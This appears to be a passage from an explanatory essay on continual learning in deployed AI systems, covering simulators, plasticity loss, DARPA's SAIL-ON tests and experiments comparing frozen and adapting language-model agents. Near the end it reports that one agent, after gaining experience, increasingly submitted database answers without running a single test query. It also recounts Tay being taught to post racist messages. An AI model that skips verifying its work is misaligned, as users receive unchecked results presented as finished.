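K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

where "behaviour" includes both inputs and outputs. An agent in an unchanging room that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because a short program can produce its future anyway. In a world of coin tosses, an agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past is no help in predicting its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but follows from what came before.

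No general procedure can compute K, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with the agent's own prediction errors. They compare the agent with a copy whose predictor stops learning now, over the same stretch of future behaviour:

interactivity ≈ Σ (frozen copy's error)² − Σ (learning agent's error)²

If the agent itself stops learning, the two sums are equal and the score is zero, so the agent is suboptimal by this measure.

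This result depends almost entirely on the choice of goal. An agent whose predictions were already perfect would also score zero, since neither copy would make any errors. To score above zero, a household robot with a complete model of the house would have to look for things it couldn't predict, perhaps by stacking the boxes until they fell over. The theorem shows that an agent must learn if its goal rewards learning, but it doesn't show that delivering boxes requires a robot to learn. The paper presents the link between interactivity and adaptability as a thesis, which it calls speculative and philosophical.

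Kumar and colleagues use a more ordinary goal, accurate prediction. They prove that a limited agent's average error is the sum of two parts. One is forgetting, which is useful information about the future that the agent had and lost. The other is "implasticity", which is useful information in a new observation that the agent failed to absorb. Losing information that no longer helps prediction adds nothing to the error. They require test environments to be ones where the best agent never stops learning, but they too don't prove that this holds in general.

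Lewandowski and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the agent observed only its own actions. It had to choose actions that a fixed predictor would get wrong but one that kept learning would get right. A deep network with ReLU activations soon failed, and its actions showed no predictable pattern. A deep linear network, which has no activation functions, kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave. Making the linear network deeper raised the score a lot, while making it wider helped only slightly.

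This result is surprising because a linear network of any depth can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. It suggests that the nonlinear parts that make networks flexible can also make continual learning unstable. Linear networks would still be unsuitable for robots, because they couldn't represent what happens when a heavy load presses the chassis onto the carpet.

### The dispute over simulators

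The big world hypothesis counts against relying on synthetic data, which many AI companies generate to make up for the shortage of human data. Sutton calls this practice "a big mistake". A simulator is a fairly small program, so it generates a small world that leaves out, for instance, the wear in a robot's motors and what other people are thinking. Javed adds that somebody has to decide which synthetic data are good. To train a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, a company would first need experts who understood echolocation well enough to simulate it.

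The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that several newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, adjust the system for real roads, and do well. Javed asked how many engineers that took. People build the simulator, find that the car behaves differently on the road, correct the simulator and try again. He would rather have the agent do this itself, by learning a simulator from its own experience and fixing it whenever a prediction fails.

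Training in simulation has had some success. In 2025 Apple researchers trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic, with no human driving data, and it beat specialised systems on several standard benchmarks, which were also simulated. A better test is Swift, a racing drone that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained in simulation. In 2023 it won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions. The result supports training in simulation, but the engineers had first corrected the simulator using data from real flights, and they warned that the drone's vision could fail if the surroundings looked different from those in training.

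Jeff Beck, a computational neuroscientist, is closer to Sutton's view. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models* (2025), he says that robots trained in simulation transfer poorly to the real world, partly because their simulators are often video-game engines designed to look plausible rather than to get the physics right.

Every simulator is a small world, as Sutton says, but that makes it a bad place to train only if the task depends on something the simulator omits. Simulators of Go and formal mathematics omit nothing, because the rules are known, and Sutton accepts those cases. A racing drone needs accurate aerodynamics, which engineers can measure. A household robot may need to predict what its owner will do with a mirror, which a simulator may omit.

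Javed is right that people usually make the corrections, and that this can be slow and incomplete, as Waymo found with closed freeway lanes. But a car that learned only from its own experience would have to enter a few closed lanes before learning to avoid them.

Sutton also says nobody has yet built a system that learns a model and then plans with it. This is too strong, since LeWM, described earlier, did both in familiar conditions. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is harder to refute.

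### What each kind of revision can change

Developers already have several ways to revise a system after release, and the methods differ in which parts of the model they can reach.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Parameters, and also the architecture and categories if engineers choose | Everything between releases |
| Learning from context | The notes and past attempts the model works from | All parameters |
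| Retrieval and tools | The documents and programs the model can use | All parameters |
| Test-time training | Some parameters, often for one input only | Usually the architecture |
| Lasting weight updates | Parameters | Usually the architecture |
| Adding component models | The list of object types | How components can interact |

Retraining can change anything, including the vocabulary, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Cursor, a code editor company, shortens the cycle by collecting data from many users of its autocomplete feature and updating the model in batches. Javed considers this an inefficient form of continual learning, because when a user wants to teach the model something specific, their data has to compete with everyone else's.

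Learning from context is the quickest method. If a robot is run by a language model, its owner can tell it that there is now a mirror at the end of the hallway, and the robot can use this at once. This works because the model's training already covered mirrors. The context selects one of the functions the frozen network can already compute, but can't add new ones.

In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that retrieval and tools can handle some inputs that no adjustment of a model's parameters can. One kind requires a fact that is in neither the parameters nor the data available during use, such as the contents of a private document. Another requires an exact calculation that is better left to a calculator. They propose a system that identifies what kind of unfamiliar input it has, then chooses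 whether to look something up, run a program, ask a person or adapt the model. They also prove that adding outside resources extends what a system can handle, a result they call tautological.

They are right about private documents. The mirror is different, because a database can contain general information about mirrors but has no record that the owner hung one up this morning. The robot has to learn that from its sensors or from the owner.

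Test-time training updates a model's parameters while it is in use. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, places it between methods that leave the weights frozen and ordinary training before release. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), a language model continues training on next-token prediction as it processes a long text, which stores the text's content in its weights. Its earlier training chose starting weights from which these updates work well. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it runs 2.7 times as fast as a standard model that attends to the whole text. The method mainly provides a more efficient memory and gives the model no information that wasn't in the text.

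### A cat in the warehouse

Beck's proposal directly addresses the vocabulary. He thinks AI has become very good at function approximation but that this won't be enough. He wants to replace the single large network with thousands of small models that each describe one type of object. Together they would resemble the list of objects in a video game. The objects have properties such as shape and mass and affect each other through a common language of forces, so a robot could combine objects it learned about in houses with others it learned about in parks.

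Suppose a cat walks into a warehouse run by such a system, which has models of boxes, forklifts and workers. None of these models predicts what the cat does, so the system's measure of surprise rises sharply and it stops. It sends a picture to a server with a huge bank of models, and the server returns seven or eight candidates, including several kinds of cat and perhaps a dog. The system watches the animal for a while, discards all but the model that predicts it best, and keeps that model as its new category for cats.

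This design is attractive because it adds one component and leaves the others unchanged, which should limit forgetting. The warehouse system also stays small. Beck proposes that it reserve some probability for interactions it has never seen, so that it can revise its beliefs quickly when one occurs. (The Bayesian models described earlier, which add categories, have no server to query.) But Beck's design is still a plan, and he gives no measurements of how well it works.

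The plan also requires that someone has already added a model of a cat to the bank. This is easy for cats, and the bank could grow as more warehouses report surprises. If nobody has modelled the object, the server has no good model to send, and the least bad candidate might be chosen. The mirror is harder still, because surprise would stay low until the robot was close to the glass. The robot would then need a new observation rule, which adding another object with a shape and a mass won't provide.

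### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Continuing to train a network after deployment doesn't work well either. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, a problem they called loss of plasticity.

In one image test, a network learned to tell two ImageNet categories apart, then moved on to a new pair, continuing through thousands of pairs. The network was scored only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier ones didn't lower its score. In one version of the test, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a linear network. The network had become worse at learning new pairs, since the later ones were no harder.

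A network starts with random weights, which give its units a variety of features to build on. Training gradually reduces that variety, leaving many units inactive or duplicating others. Continual backpropagation counters this by repeatedly resetting a tiny fraction of the least useful units during otherwise ordinary training. Each gets new random incoming weights, and outgoing weights of zero so that the reset doesn't disturb the network's output. Further training determines whether the unit becomes useful. This method kept accuracy high through thousands of tasks. A penalty on large weights, a much older technique, also helped a good deal.

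Dohare and colleagues also tested a simulated four-legged robot while repeatedly changing the friction under its feet. Ordinary reinforcement learning adapted less and less well to the changes, while continual backpropagation with a small weight penalty kept the robot walking. The household robot needs a similar ability when it moves onto a new carpet.

Later work has looked for the cause of plasticity loss. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that linear models and some deep linear networks don't lose plasticity, which fits their result on interactivity. They then built nonlinear networks from pairs of sine and cosine units, and these networks keep part of that advantage.

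These methods keep a network able to learn, but they don't by themselves stop it from forgetting. To prevent forgetting, Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. He says this makes forgetting "totally curable", but Sequoia Capital's interview contains no measurements to support the claim. Javed adds that the method probably can't be applied to existing models, because a network has to learn its step sizes from the start of training.

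### Rules that change during the game

In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA began SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme on what happens when the world changes while a system is operating. An agent began with the normal version of a task, such as CartPole, Monopoly or a game resembling Minecraft. At some point the testers changed the rules without telling it. They measured how soon the agent detected the change and how much of its performance it recovered. One group of researchers built the agents and another designed the changes, so developers couldn't prepare for them. Boult and colleagues' theory of novelty and Goel and colleagues' agent, both described in the first section, came out of this work.

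One of the clearest successes was in CartPole, where Wiktor Piotrowski, Roni Stern and colleagues gave an agent a written model of the physics. The agent compared the movement it predicted with the movement it observed. When the two differed too much, it searched for small changes to the model, such as stronger gravity or a longer pole, that would explain what it saw. It adapted very quickly to changes of this kind, and a person could read what it had concluded.

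The agent could do this because its designers had listed the quantities that might change. SAIL-ON's tests surprised the agents and their developers, but the testers had to invent and program each surprise, so by Boult and colleagues' own argument these surprises still came from a closed world.

### Frozen and adapting agents compared

The first section suggested comparing a system that keeps learning with a frozen copy of itself. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave a nine-billion-parameter language model 109 tasks in four environments: fixing bugs in one code repository, organising files through a set of apps, measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to one database. The tasks arrived one at a time within each environment, and the model made 16 scored attempts at each task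 before learning anything from it. A higher score therefore meant that earlier tasks had helped with later ones.

Some versions kept past attempts in context, while others updated their weights using either GRPO or SDPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. SDPO trains the model to imitate the predictions it makes when it can also see feedback or a successful attempt.

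| Version | Code | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no memory | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO only | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past successes in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Past successes and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Learning during use clearly helped, and most of the gain required no change to the weights. This counts against Sutton's view that a system with fixed weights isn't really learning, at least over streams of 21 to 44 related tasks. The results of the two best versions are too close to rank them with confidence. The comparison was also unequal, because the adapting versions used extra computing and got more practice on each task after the scored attempts.

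With past attempts in context, the model looked up less documentation, which saved time, but it also began to skip checks of its own work. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running a single test query. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking. On one task, splitting an electricity bill between roommates, the frozen model succeeded in 6 of 16 attempts, a version with context in 10, and a version with context and GRPO in all 16. With SDPO instead of GRPO, it never succeeded, and in one attempt it mistook the user's siblings for the roommates.

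*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on an eight-billion-parameter model and finds that none suits every kind of change. One test used facts that changed in Wikipedia from month to month and others that stayed the same. The paper likens this to the frame problem, since a learner has to work out which of its beliefs a change affects. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, learned the most new facts, but its score on them reached only 0.24 out of 1, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A method that trains the model to stay close to its earlier version did worse, with its score on unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO was the only weight-update method that didn't gain on one set of facts at the expense of the other.

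The methods ranked differently when the model had to predict from company reports whether a share price would rise. The signal was weak and noisy, so GRPO often reinforced wrong answers and made the model worse. The method that kept the model close to its earlier version improved accuracy on later years from about 50% to 62%, though few later years were left to test on by the end of the sequence. A designer would therefore have to know roughly what kind of change to expect before choosing a learning method, which is part of the original problem.

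Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on Bosch maintenance records covering 25 product configurations that entered production over five years. The factory's machines generate too much data to store in full and retrain on repeatedly. Continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included simple further training and a separate model for each configuration. New configurations are a mild form of novelty, but factories encounter them often.

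### The price of a changing system

The best-known drawback of learning after deployment is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites something old. In the paper's test of successive subjects, GEPA raised the model's accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. Training on large batches of data from many users, as Cursor does, reduces the problem, but a robot in one house has only a single stream of experience.

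A system that learns from its surroundings can also learn from people who want to mislead it. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages.

A third drawback is that the checks made before release no longer describe the system. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this "loss of certification" matters more than the cost of computing. A released model has test results, security reviews and sometimes an outside approval, all for one particular set of weights. The paper proposes a way of learning that never alters the released file. That may solve the paperwork problem, but a safety review is about behaviour, and any update that teaches the model something useful changes its behaviour.

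The same is true of learning from context, where the weights don't change. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent stopped checking its database queries only after it had gained some experience. A test of the newly released model would have shown the agent checking them properly.

Developers can test each update before installing it, but the risk of missing a harmful one grows with the number of updates. Suppose the tests miss one harmful update in a hundred. In the worst case, where every update is harmful, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 nightly updates is 63%. If only one update in twenty is harmful, the chance is about 5%. Nobody knows the right figures for a household robot, and they would depend on what the robot had met that day. Testing also takes time, so the robot would still be using yesterday's model when it reached the mirror.
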